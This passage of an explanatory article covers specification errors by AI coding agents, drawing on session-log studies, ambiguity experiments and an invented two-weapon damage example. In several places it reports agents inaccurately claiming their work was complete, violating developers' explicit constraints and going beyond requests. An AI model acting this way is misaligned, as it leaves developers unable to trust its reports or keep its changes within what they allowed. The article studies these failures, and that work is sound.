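# Specification errors when AI agents modify existing software

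## What a specification error is, with a two-weapon example

A specification error is code that correctly implements a misunderstanding of what someone asked for or of how an existing program works. The code compiles, runs and often passes its tests, but does the wrong thing. Programmers have long made this mistake, and AI coding agents make it too, for instance when a developer asks them to extend an old program or port it (rewrite it for another language, framework or platform while keeping its behaviour).

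A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to carry out a software task. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples. The model only produces text. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, which is ordinary code that parses the model's output and controls the loop. If the output contains a command to open a file, the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the model's next input.

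### How an agent changes a program, and where meaning gets lost

The developer types a request, often only a sentence or two. The agent searches the project for files that look relevant and reads some of them. It writes an edit, runs the tests or the program, and edits again if something fails. Then it reports what it did.

Meaning can be lost at any of these steps, starting with the request, because the developer has a whole behaviour in mind and writes down only part of it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of logs of real sessions, gives the example of a developer who asked for pagination and wanted pages to click through. The agent built infinite scroll, which can also reasonably be called pagination.

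During the search, the agent reads only a few of the many files, and the relevant convention may be in one it never opened. Tang and colleagues found agents settling too early on a plausible account of the project, for example treating a build failure in one particular file as a cache problem. In long sessions, the agent can also lose track of an early decision. In one of their examples, it went back to an earlier visual style.

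Sometimes an instruction is lost because the tool fails to pass it to the agent. In a post on Google's AI developer forum, *Diff comments seem to be frequently lost and ignored*, a user describes attaching a comment to a proposed change and watching the agent guess what the comment said. This is one person's account of one tool, so it shows that instructions can be lost this way, but not how often that matters.

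The test run catches crashes and violations of the expectations written into the tests. If the agent wrote the tests and the code from the same interpretation of the request, they will agree, but this is little evidence that the interpretation is correct. The final report has a similar weakness because it tends to reuse the words of the request. A developer who asked for X and reads "X is done" can't tell which interpretation of X the agent implemented.

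### The two-weapon example

In this invented example, a game character fights with a sword in the main hand and a dagger in the off hand. The sword averages 4.5 damage and the dagger 3.5, and the character has a Strength bonus of 4. The game is designed to add the full bonus to the main weapon's damage and half the bonus to the off-hand weapon's.

The old code does not have the rule yet, so the developer asks a coding agent for it: "the second weapon gets half Strength". To the developer, the second weapon is obviously the one in the off hand. But the old code keeps the two weapons in a list, with the off-hand weapon at index 0 and the main weapon at index 1. (Most programming languages count list positions from zero, so index 1 is the second entry.) The agent finds the list, takes "second" to mean the second entry, and writes this:

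```python
# existing code
weapons = [dagger, sword]

# the agent's change
def average_damage(index, strength_bonus):
    if index == 1:                           # the second weapon
        strength_bonus = strength_bonus / 2
    return weapons[index].average + strength_bonus
```

Every line does what its comment promises, but the wrong weapon loses half its bonus.

| Weapon | Intended damage | Damage in the agent's code |
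|---|---|---|
| Sword (main hand) | 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 | 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 |
| Dagger (off hand) | 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 | 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 |
| Both together | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The bottom row shows that total damage is the same either way, so a player who attacks with both weapons may not notice the error for a long time, and a test that checks only the total will pass. But the dagger now hits harder than the sword, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

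Off-hand rules also go wrong in real games. In a post on the game studio Obsidian's forum, *Inaccurate does not apply to off-hand weapons*, a player equips a blunderbuss in each hand and finds that the accuracy penalty doesn't apply to the off-hand one. The player doesn't mention a coding agent or give a cause for the bug, so it only resembles the invented example.

### The terms

The *specification* is everything that should determine what the software does: the request, the documents, the tests and, in a port, the old program. A design note that gives the off-hand weapon half the Strength bonus is part of the specification, and so is a test whose expected value for the dagger is 5.5. *Intent* is what the developer wants the software to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For example, a developer who asks for a "delete" button may also want an undo.

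*Ambiguity* is wording that allows two or more readings which lead to different behaviour. The last condition matters, because most sentences have several readings and most of the differences never reach the code. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, put the condition formally. Let 𝕀(R) be the set of plausible interpretations of a requirement R, and let F_I(x) be the output that interpretation I calls for on input x. Then R is ambiguous for code generation only when

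∃ I, I′ ∈ 𝕀(R) and an input x such that F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x).

One of their examples is an instruction to remove duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one programmer keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 5. The two-weapon request also meets the definition, because one reading gives 5.5 for the dagger and the other gives 7.5. But both readings give the same numbers for a character with a Strength bonus of zero, so a developer who happened to test with that character would see nothing wrong.

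The formula doesn't specify who must find an interpretation plausible. In *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) call a requirement ambiguous if it still has several interpretations for a reader who knows the context, which includes the rest of the document, the application and the system. By that standard, the same sentence can be clear to one reader and ambiguous to another. Anyone who has read the design note, for example, knows which weapon "second" refers to.

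*Underspecification* is the absence of information needed to choose between possible behaviours. For example, "Round the damage to a whole number" does not specify whether 5.5 becomes 5 or 6. Yang and colleagues treat this as a type of ambiguity, which they call vagueness. In their example, the task is to find the product of a number's digits. For 3526, the answer is 180 if all the digits count and 15 if only the odd ones do. Few readers who see only the short instruction would think of the odd digits, because an instruction with a missing detail can still look complete.

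Older writers also put ambiguity and underspecification under one heading. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) report in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* that Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg traced ambiguity to two sources, missing information and communication errors. Gause and Weinberg's example of missing information is a request for something to protect a small group of people from a hostile environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station would all satisfy it. The distinction is still useful to someone working with an agent, because better wording can fix an ambiguous phrase, but an underspecified request needs a fact or a decision that nobody has yet supplied.

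An *implicit requirement* is a condition that a change must meet but the request does not state, such as a convention of the codebase. For example, a request to "add a nickname field to the player profile" implicitly requires that old saved games still load. In the two-weapon program, the order of the list is such a convention. Other functions may depend on the off-hand weapon being at index 0, so an agent that swapped the entries to tidy the list could break them.

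A *false premise* is an assumption in a request that is not true of the software. "Reuse the existing off-hand penalty" contains one if the program has no such penalty. A request to halve the bonus for "the off-hand weapon at index 1" would also contain one. That request is more precise than the original but would do more harm, because an agent that followed it exactly would produce the same wrong numbers and appear to have the developer's approval.

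### Ordinary bugs and ignored instructions

Suppose the agent had correctly taken the second weapon to be the dagger but put a pair of brackets in the wrong place, computing (3.5 + 4) / 2 instead of 3.5 + 4 / 2. The dagger would do 3.75 damage instead of 5.5. This is an ordinary bug, because the agent understood the request but wrote the wrong code. Tang and colleagues call it faulty implementation.

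Or suppose the developer had added "change only the damage formula", and the agent had also rewritten the inventory code. The instruction was clear and the agent did not follow it. Tang and colleagues label this a violation of a developer constraint. In one of their cases, an agent expanded a minimal database change, which only had to allow empty values in a single column, into a full migration workflow.

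Telling a specification error from an ordinary bug requires comparing what the developer wanted, how the agent interpreted the request (its plan or report often shows this), and what the code does. In a specification error, the code does what the agent intended, but the agent's interpretation differs from what the developer wanted. In an ordinary bug, the code doesn't do what the agent intended. The usual debugging loop is good at finding bugs but poor at finding specification errors, because the agent checks the code against its own interpretation. If it misinterpreted the two-weapon request, repeating that check won't reveal the error.

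Tang and colleagues' categories do not match this division exactly. They use "misalignment" for any breakdown that becomes visible when a developer pushes back, and about 27% of the episodes they collected involve misread intent. They put wrong diagnoses of the project in a separate category. The specification errors in that category are the cases where an agent misreads the existing design and builds on the misreading. Wrongly blaming the cache for a broken build is not a specification error, because no one's specification is involved.

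It is also not always possible to tell from a log which kind of error occurred. A halved sword looks the same whether the agent chose index 1 by reasoning or by a slip. In about half of the faulty-implementation episodes, the conversation did not show why the code was wrong.

### Unnoticed ambiguity in human projects

Requirements engineers, who determine and document what software must do, described this failure long before language models wrote code. In 2001 Kamsties and colleagues observed that developers can build a system that doesn't behave as its users intended, yet "honestly believe they have followed the requirements". Berry and colleagues call the mechanism unconscious disambiguation. The reader settles on the first meaning that comes to mind without noticing that there are others. They note that Gause ranked it among the five most important sources of requirements failure.

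Berry and colleagues take their best example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey. A tank's pumps must shut off if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies continuously, so the condition could refer to the mean over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the ambiguity. Suppose waves make the level swing between 98 and 106 metres every couple of seconds. The mean is well over the limit, but the minimum over any four seconds is below it, so the pumps keep running. Berry and colleagues admit that they had assumed the minimum too, because they had read nothing about waves in the text leading up to the example.

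The pump sentence is good English, which seems typical of ambiguous requirements. Kamsties and colleagues cite a requirements document in which reviewers reported 4 ambiguities of language and 54 that depended on knowledge of the system. Their checklist for inspectors includes words of order such as "first", "before" and "last", which, like "second", can refer to more than one thing in the surrounding text.

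The writer cannot be relied on to catch the problem either. *Ambiguity Identification and Measurement of NL Texts for RE* points out that the writer was as unaware of the other reading as the reader was. Translating the sentence into a formal notation does not help by itself. Kamsties and colleagues warn that the translator may misread it without noticing and produce an "unambiguously wrong" formal requirement. The line `if index == 1` is an example, since code is a formal notation.

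Practitioners believe that flaws in requirements do a lot of damage. *Characterizing Requirements Smells* (2024) reports interviews with ten experienced engineers at MBDA Italy, a company in a safety-critical industry, who put ambiguity among both the most severe and the most frequent of these flaws. The interviews measured perceived harm, and experiments on wording have found smaller effects. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) discusses three studies in which people modeled a system's actors and objects from written requirements. Passive sentences made the models slightly less complete.

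Studies of finished projects have found little damage from ambiguous requirements. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) examines a data-processing system that its makers abandoned after more than 40,000 hours of work, against an estimate of 10,000. The contractor blamed ambiguous requirements for many of the reported issues, and three professionals who read a sample of 102 requirements interpreted 66 of them differently. The researchers then traced the causes of 40 serious issues, including 5 chosen because ambiguity seemed a likely cause. They blamed ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of the requirement, the testers had rejected it based on another valid reading, the testers had respected the contractor's freedom of design, and clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement. Only one issue met all four conditions.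 It came from a requirement that batch processing finish "within a reasonable time frame", and it took up about 550 hours of work. Incorrect implementation caused 27 of the 40 issues.

The count is probably somewhat too low for present purposes. Five more issues had no matching requirement, and some of those might count as underspecification. The label "incorrect implementation" also rested on the contractor's admission that the behaviour was undesired, so some issues with that label could still have been misreadings that somebody later conceded. On the other hand, the contractor had every motive to blame the document.

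A second team, which included Daniel Berry, a co-author of the handbook on ambiguity, got a similar result. *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013) found no correlation between requirement ambiguity and project success across 40 industrial projects. The team also traced defects to their causes. According to *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016), ambiguity caused only 3 of the 100 defects they examined, and all 3 were cheap to repair.

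Ribeiro reasonably objected that both teams had drawn random samples, which can easily miss a rare, expensive mistake. She searched three specifications for the kinds of ambiguity that people are least likely to notice, then showed each project's chief requirements engineer the ones that could do the most damage. The worst document had one such ambiguity for every 3.33 pages. In *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, Ribeiro and Berry (2020) report that none of those the engineers reviewed had caused expensive damage. The project teams had never noticed the ambiguities, but they all seem to have resolved them in the same way.

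These findings are evidence against assuming that every ambiguous sentence will cause serious problems, but they come from projects where people discussed the requirements. The contractor studied by de Bruijn and Dekkers knew from the start that the document was unclear and held workshops with the customer to clarify it. Ribeiro and Berry credit the inspections and discussions in a serious requirements process with bringing everyone to the same interpretation. A developer who types one sentence to an agent and gets back a finished change has had no such process. Two designers who had spent a year on the game would both take "the second weapon" to mean the dagger, so the ambiguity would do no harm, but the agent had only a list with two entries to help it interpret the phrase.

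## How often agents misread developers in real sessions

Some developers publish the logs of their sessions with coding agents, which record what they asked for, what the agent did and how they reacted. Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 of these sessions, from 1,639 repositories, and found 16,118 cases where the agent's behavior conflicted with what the developer wanted. Developers complained about all of these errors, and about 27% of them involved misread intent. That percentage is a share of the errors, not the chance that an agent will misread the next request.

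### How the researchers found the errors

Most of the sessions (14,789) came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents as text files. They date from September 2024 to April 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected the other 5,785 through Entire.io, a tool that logs sessions and links them to commits, the saved sets of changes in a project's history. About three in five of all sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest on the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

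Tang and colleagues count a misalignment only if the developer pushes back. If the developer of the two-weapon game tried out the new rule, saw the dagger doing 7.5 damage and typed "no, the dagger should get half", that would count as one episode. If the developer instead opened the file and changed the index by hand, the log would contain no complaint and the study would miss the error.

The researchers used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, to search the sessions. It read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may only make sense next to an instruction in the third, and it had to support every suspected episode with quotations. It still raised many false alarms. When the researchers checked 100 of its records by hand, they found that it had flagged problems no developer had complained about and marked work as skipped when the log might have left it out.

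They therefore had the model review every record again to judge whether the quotations supported the claim. Of the 29,896 records, 16,118 (53.9%) passed. In about a fifth of the rejected records, the claim was that an agent had misread the developer's intention, but the quotations contained no correction from the developer.

Two experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% genuine. They also found that the model had missed little in a sample of 30 sessions, scoring it 1.77 out of 2 for completeness. The labels for what went wrong matched the experts' agreed answer 84% of the time.

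The cause labels are less reliable. The two experts gave the same cause in only 65% of cases, and the model matched their final answer in 72%. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, labeled the same episodes and agreed with the first model on the cause 60% of the time. In 27% of episodes, the cause is unlabeled because the log did not show it.

### What went wrong

| What went wrong | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
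|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a developer's constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Diagnosed the project wrongly | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Botched a command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

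The shares add up to about 130% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label. In one session, a developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides to a squarer format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. Tang and colleagues labelled this as both misread intent and going beyond the request.

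In about three quarters of the constraint violations, the agent didn't follow a clear instruction, so better wording probably wouldn't have helped those developers much.

In an inaccurate self-report, the agent typically claims success too early. One developer asked an agent to check, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place, but in the next message the developer reported that the feature crashed because a database column was missing.

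The categories closest to specification errors are misread intent and wrong project diagnosis. Their shares add up to 38.5%, but some episodes may have both labels, so between 27% and 38.5% of episodes have at least one. The share of specification errors could be lower still, because some wrong diagnoses, like the one in which the agent blamed the cache, are not specification errors.

### Filling gaps in the request

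According to Tang and colleagues, agents that misread intent usually turned a loose request into something specific and plausible that the developer did not want, rather than misunderstanding the whole request. The researchers traced 44.10% of these episodes to an underspecified instruction. These cases made up about one in eight of all the episodes in the study.

The developer in the pagination example typed only "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and said, in a short list of steps, that it would make the page scrollable. The word "scrollable" was the clue that the agent meant infinite scroll, but it is easy to overlook in a reply that begins by agreeing to add pagination. The developer found out when they tried the page, and asked how to get to the next page. The agent replied that there was no need, because the page already had "infinite scroll pagination".

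Nothing in this exchange would have caused a test to fail, and even after the developer's question, the agent still treated its work as what the developer had asked for. Similarly, if the developer of the two-weapon game asked "why is the sword so weak?", the agent could answer that the second weapon gets half Strength, as requested.

### Acting before reading enough

Agents most often misdiagnosed a project because they settled on an explanation too early (41.01%), which Tang and colleagues call premature action. In the cache example, the developer pasted a build error that named a source file. The agent replied that the file did not exist in the current project and blamed an outdated configuration. The developer ran the build again and got the same error from the same file.

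That looks like premature action too, but the study lists the cause as impossible to determine. The log doesn't show what the agent had read, so the agent could have searched for the file in the wrong folder or not searched at all.

People could also disagree about the cause of the two-weapon error. One person might blame the underspecified request, and another might say the agent acted before looking for the design note. Whether a request contains enough information depends partly on what the agent can be expected to look up. This may be one reason the experts so often disagreed about causes, and it means the 44% and 41% figures are rough.

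Some misreadings of existing code are in neither category. One developer asked for more thorough tests, and the agent wrote a test that expected a date function to return 1961, but the function returned 1936. The agent had misread the existing design by assuming a rule for correcting years that the function did not follow. Tang and colleagues labelled this as faulty implementation, with premature action as the cause. The developer noticed because the test failed, but it would have passed if the agent had changed the function to match it.

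### Code editors, the command line and the trend

Developers complain more often in code editors than on the command line. Tang and colleagues counted 0.132 episodes per developer message in editors and 0.051 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly one complaint about misread intent per 27 messages in editors and one per 80 on the command line.

The kinds of error also differ. The share of faulty code is nearly three times as high in editor sessions as on the command line, and developers' instructions are more often underspecified (17.65% of episodes against 11.15%). On the command line, almost half of the episodes involve a violated constraint. The researchers suggest that people work closely with the agent in an editor but hand over larger jobs on the command line. They caution that the two groups also use different agents for different tasks,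 so moving to the command line would not necessarily reduce misreadings.

Command-line users may also notice fewer mistakes. A developer who watches each edit appear in an editor has more chances to object than one who hands over a job and comes back to a finished change. The logs can't separate this from a real difference in how often agents go wrong.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell by an average of about 0.008 a month. Wrong diagnoses and faulty code made up a shrinking share of the episodes, while the shares of constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew. Tang and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for code that passes tests and for sounding finished, because it is harder to measure whether an agent kept to a constraint or reported honestly.

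The share of misread intent also fell, but this seems to be because command-line sessions, which have a lower share, became more common. For example, if the command line went from supplying 10% of the episodes to 70%, the overall share would drop from 28.0% to 25.5% without any change in either setting. Within editors and within the command line, the share actually rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant.

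There is no good evidence that misread intent became a smaller share of the problem. Developers may still have run into it less often, since episodes per message were falling. But part of that fall may come from the growth of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message.

### How often developers push back and agents ask

Baumann and colleagues measured a broader category, pushback, in their own data. They had a language model label whether each developer message pushed back against what the agent had just done. Pushback includes corrections, refusals ("undo that") and reports that something doesn't work. In the April 2026 version of their paper, developers using Claude Code pushed back after 39% of turns and interrupted the agent during another 5%. A turn is one developer message and everything the agent does in response.

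The 44% in the paper's abstract combines the 39% of turns with pushback and the 5% that were interrupted. Tang and colleagues quote the pushback figure as 41% and do not explain the difference. Excluding interrupted turns from the total would give 41% (39 / 95), but this may be a coincidence.

The figures have changed again as the dataset has grown. In the September 2026 version, which covers almost 18,000 sessions, pushback occurs in 45.7% of turns and interruptions in 4.5%, or 50.2% together. The conference listing of *SWE-chat* still gives the earlier 44%. Baumann and colleagues found the rates fairly stable from January to September, so the increase doesn't show that agents got worse. New projects and users that joined the dataset in the meantime could account for some of the change.

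The gap between the two studies is much larger. Tang and colleagues found one misalignment episode for every 20 command-line messages, although most of their command-line sessions come from SWE-chat, where developers push back after about two turns in five. The rates probably differ mainly because the studies count different things. One misalignment episode can include several rounds of pushback, and Tang and colleagues excluded any episode that the quotations did not clearly support.

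Pushback also includes cases in which the agent did nothing wrong. The labelling instructions in *SWE-chat* count "actually, let's do X instead" as a correction, even if the developer just changed their mind. The model that applied these instructions correctly told pushback from ordinary messages 79% of the time when tested on 100 messages that people had labelled. The pushback rates therefore don't show that agents misread 40% or 50% of requests.

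Some of the pushback comes from misreadings. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the developer's corrections, and never checked its assumption about which setting controlled the effect. An agent that has decided to use index 1 for the off-hand weapon could make the same mistake if the developer says only that the damage is still wrong.

Agents rarely ask before they act. The April version reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 1.4% of turns, and the September version reports about 3%. It asks more often when developers want code written (6.8% of turns) than when they want an explanation or a test (2.7%). The low April figure surprised Baumann and colleagues because Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, had reported a much higher one.

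The contrast with the pushback rate suggests that agents often leave developers to discover wrong guesses. This doesn't mean agents should ask in 40% of turns, because many of the complaints concern bugs or changes of plan, which asking first would not have prevented.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Neither study can detect a misreading that the developer doesn't notice. In the two-weapon game, a developer who checks only that the total damage is still 14.0 will move on to the next feature. The log will then show a request, a change and a new request, as it would if the agent had understood correctly.

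This affects the percentages as well as the totals. Suppose agents make 100 misreadings and 100 bugs that crash the program, and that developers notice 40 of the misreadings and 90 of the crashes. The logs will contain 130 complaints, of which 31% concern misreadings, although misreadings were half of the errors. In general, if n_i is the number of errors of kind i and d_i is the fraction that developers notice and complain about, the share of that kind in the logs is

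s_i = n_i d_i / Σ_j n_j d_j.

The studies measure s_i, and nobody can calculate n_i from it without knowing d_i for each kind of error. For specification errors, d_i is probably low because the code runs and the agent's report sounds right. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is uneven, and they expect the logs to capture constraint violations more completely than small coding errors, which developers often fix themselves without telling the agent. The 27% for misread intent could therefore be too high or too low as a share of all errors, but the number of misreadings counted is almost certainly too low.

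In the April version of *SWE-chat*, work on user interfaces had the highest rate of pushback, at 75%. This fits the account above, since a misplaced button is easier to see than a wrong number in a damage formula. But people also have strong tastes about how a page should look, which would raise the rate even if agents misread interface requests no more often than other requests.

Measuring how much of the agents' code developers keep misses unnoticed misreadings, which count as successes because the developer commits the code. The share of agent-written lines that ended up in a commit is 44.3% in the April version and 59.4% in the September version. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the committed code, 59% of its lines survived, compared with 38% where the developer wrote part of it. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean better code or less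 checking.

The collection method misses some errors that developers noticed. Entire.io saves a log only when the developer commits something, so SWE-chat omits sessions in which the developer gave up and discarded everything. Both datasets also contain sessions only from people who chose to publish them, mostly early adopters with public projects. They include few sessions from companies with large, old and poorly documented programs, where an agent would have more unwritten conventions to misread.

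To count the misreadings that nobody noticed, researchers would have to know what each developer wanted and compare it with what the finished code does. A log contains only what the developer typed. In an experiment, researchers can define the intended behaviour first, give the model an unclear or incomplete description of it, and then test the model's code against the intended behaviour.

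## Writing the request and what vague words do to the code

Yang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on 1,304 small tasks, each to write a single Python function. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), so they already had clear descriptions and tests. The researchers made the descriptions ambiguous, gave both versions to six language models and ran the original tests on the resulting code. The share of programs that passed was on average 7.22 percentage points lower with the ambiguous descriptions.

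They had a language model rewrite every description in four ways: using a word with two meanings, a sentence with two possible structures, a phrase with two meanings, or a missing detail. A second agent checked whether the new versions sounded natural and whether the change would affect the code. One task is to pick out the strings that contain a given "pattern", which could mean literal text or a regular expression, a notation in which `a.c` matches both "abc" and "axc". The function's name, `filter_by_substring`, still suggests the literal reading.

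People then checked 1,312 of the 5,216 rewrites, which took more than 246 hours. Each rewrite had to keep the original behaviour as one plausible reading and allow at least one other. The tests accept only the original reading, so a program that follows another reading fails even though the rewrite permits that reading. A developer who had the original behaviour in mind would also reject that program.

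### How much the models lost

More than half of the average drop comes from GPT-4. On the BigCodeBench tasks, it lost between 27 and 32 points whatever the kind of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. On HumanEval+, it lost between 4 and 13 points, much like most of the others. The large and uniform drop on BigCodeBench looks more like a problem with how GPT-4 handled the rewritten prompts than evidence that ambiguity hurts highly advanced models most, as Yang and colleagues conclude. Without GPT-4, the average drop in the published figures is about 4.2 points.

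The models are also old. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and DeepSeek-R1, the newest of the six, in January 2025, so the drop may be a different size for current agents.

On HumanEval+, missing details hurt performance more than the other kinds of ambiguity did for five of the six models. This is probably because a model can use the rest of the description to interpret an odd phrase, but not to recover a missing fact.

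The same description also produced different programs. Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs per description, then measured the share of program pairs in which one program passed at least one test that the other failed. On HumanEval+, this share rose from 14.09% with clear descriptions to 28.29% with unclear ones for GPT-4, and from 5.67% to 22.07% for Qwen-2.5-Coder. Clear descriptions still produced some conflicts because models' ordinary bugs also cause them. The measure misses some differences, since two programs that fail the same tests with different wrong answers count as agreeing.

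Asking the model whether a description is ambiguous may not help a developer avoid these problems. When Yang and colleagues tried this with five of the models, about half of the descriptions the models flagged were clear. Each comparison had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous descriptions, so flagging them at random would have worked about as well.

### Measuring disagreement with entropy

Another approach is to look at the programs a model writes instead of asking its opinion of the text. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, have a model write several programs from one description and run them all on the same inputs. They put programs with identical outputs in the same group and calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how hard it is to predict which group the next program will belong to. If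 p_i is the share of programs in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose ten agents each receive the request "the second weapon gets half Strength", and the developer runs their programs for a character with a Strength bonus of 4. Six programs give the dagger 5.5 damage and four give it 7.5. The calculation is

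- for the group of six, −0.6 × log₂ 0.6 = 0.44
- for the group of four, −0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.53
- in total, H = 0.97 bits.

This is almost as uncertain as a coin toss. If all ten programs give the same answer, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0.

The result depends on the inputs and on chance. With a Strength bonus of zero, all ten programs would fall into one group. If an agent takes a rarer reading one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten programs will use it. An ordinary bug in one program also creates an extra group, even if the request was clear.

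### When every program is wrong

A more serious limit is that the entropy calculation doesn't include what the developer wanted. All ten agents in the two-weapon game find the same list with two entries, and they could all take "second" to mean index 1. The entropy would then be 0, the same as for a perfectly clear request, whether or not the developer meant that.

This happened in one of Jia and colleagues' tasks. The function had to remove all links that "repeat" from a list of links between points in a network. As with the duplicate numbers in Yang and colleagues' example, this could mean deleting every copy of a repeated link or keeping one. The description included an example in which only 2–3 should remain from the links 1–2, 2–3 and 2–1, so every copy had to be deleted. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs, and all 20 contradicted the example by keeping 1–2 as well.

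Programs written by different models can also agree on the wrong behaviour. *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes six agents that each built a rate limiter, a program that restricts how often a client can use a service, from the same vague description. Each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time, and each request costs some of them. The course's rules require the program to reject a request that costs zero tokens, but all six programs accepted it. Five also accepted a request that cost −1 tokens, and in four of them this pushed the client's balance above its maximum. This was a classroom demonstration rather than a controlled study. Five of the agents ran on three kinds of Anthropic model and the sixth on an OpenAI model, so switching models would not necessarily have exposed the problem.

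A majority can be wrong too. In another of Jia and colleagues' tasks, 18 of 20 programs took the wrong reading and 2 took the right one, so a majority vote would have picked a wrong program. The entropy of 0.47 bits would still have been a useful warning.

### Repairing the description

Jia and colleagues' tool, SpecFix, therefore also uses the examples in a description. It has the model write 20 programs, groups them by their outputs and checks which groups reproduce the examples. If any do, it treats the largest such group as the intended reading. If none do, as with the network links, it has the model correct one of the wrong programs until it reproduces the examples. It then shows the model the right program and the wrong ones, and asks for a small change to the description that fits the right program and rules out the wrong ones.

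For the network links, the new description included the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input". With this version, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the correct program every time.

Across four models and three benchmarks, SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions and raised the share of correct programs by 4.09 points overall. Jia and colleagues report a 30.9% improvement on the changed descriptions, which must be a relative figure, because the overall gain implies a gain of roughly 9 points on those descriptions (4.09 / 0.4358). The new descriptions also improved results by 10.48% for models that had not helped to write them, so the original wording was at least part of the problem.

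An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), tests the method's two parts separately and together, using GPT-4o on HumanEval+. Reducing entropy alone improved the pass rate by 0.9%, matching the examples alone by 4.2%, and doing both by 6.8%. Making the model more consistent helps little without something to indicate which reading is right.

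The same version tests a simpler method, in which the model decides whether a description is ambiguous and rewrites it using the most likely interpretation. This lowered the pass rate for all three models on both benchmarks. A developer who asks an agent to "make my prompt clearer" without adding information could get a similar result, because the agent may write its own guess into the request. Even with SpecFix, in one set of about 120 rewrites by GPT-4o, about 31 improved the results and 17 made them worse.

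### What real requests leave out

These experiments used isolated functions, but a coding agent can search the project for whatever the request leaves out. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents cope with incomplete requests. They took the opening requests from the SWE-chat sessions, removed those written by a tool or another model, and compared the remaining 718 with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from problem reports in real software projects.

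In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with a small detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks gave this little information. The comparison doesn't cover anything the developers may have added later in the session.

Kim and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 sort the sentences of 381 benchmark tasks by the kind of information they contained. This let them remove one kind at a time without changing the project, the tests or the correct solution.

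| Information | In real requests | In benchmark tasks | Average effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | 5.4% | 73.5% | −8.0 points |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% | No consistent effect |
| Environment, such as software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% | No consistent effect |
| Reason for the feature (feature requests) | 8.9% | 96.1% | −3.4 points |

When requests were as bare as the real ones, the average solve rate across seven models was 6.4 points lower than with the original descriptions. The drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on features. *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) had also argued that formal problem reports make agents look better than they are, especially at fixing bugs.

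One of the bare requests, for a tool that builds documentation, is "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing". An agent could make the tool treat the two spellings as separate terms, or have it merge them and drop the warning. One more sentence in the request could say which behaviour is wanted. Feature requests probably have this problem less because they already describe what the software should do.

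The effect of stating the reason was less certain. Removing it lowered one model's score by 7.1 points, but the other three dropped by only 1.8 to 2.8 points, which could be chance. Rewriting the tasks in a casual style without removing anything had no consistent effect, so developers don't need to polish their sentences.

The 8 points for desired behaviour may be too high for an ordinary request. SWE-bench Pro comes with a list of requirements that describes what the tests will check, and Kim and colleagues merged that list into the task before sorting the sentences, so some of the sentences they removed may have matched the tests more closely than anything a developer would write. They also did not test the strongest models available, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

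### Rewriting the two-weapon request

The developer of the two-weapon game could replace "the second weapon gets half Strength" with this:

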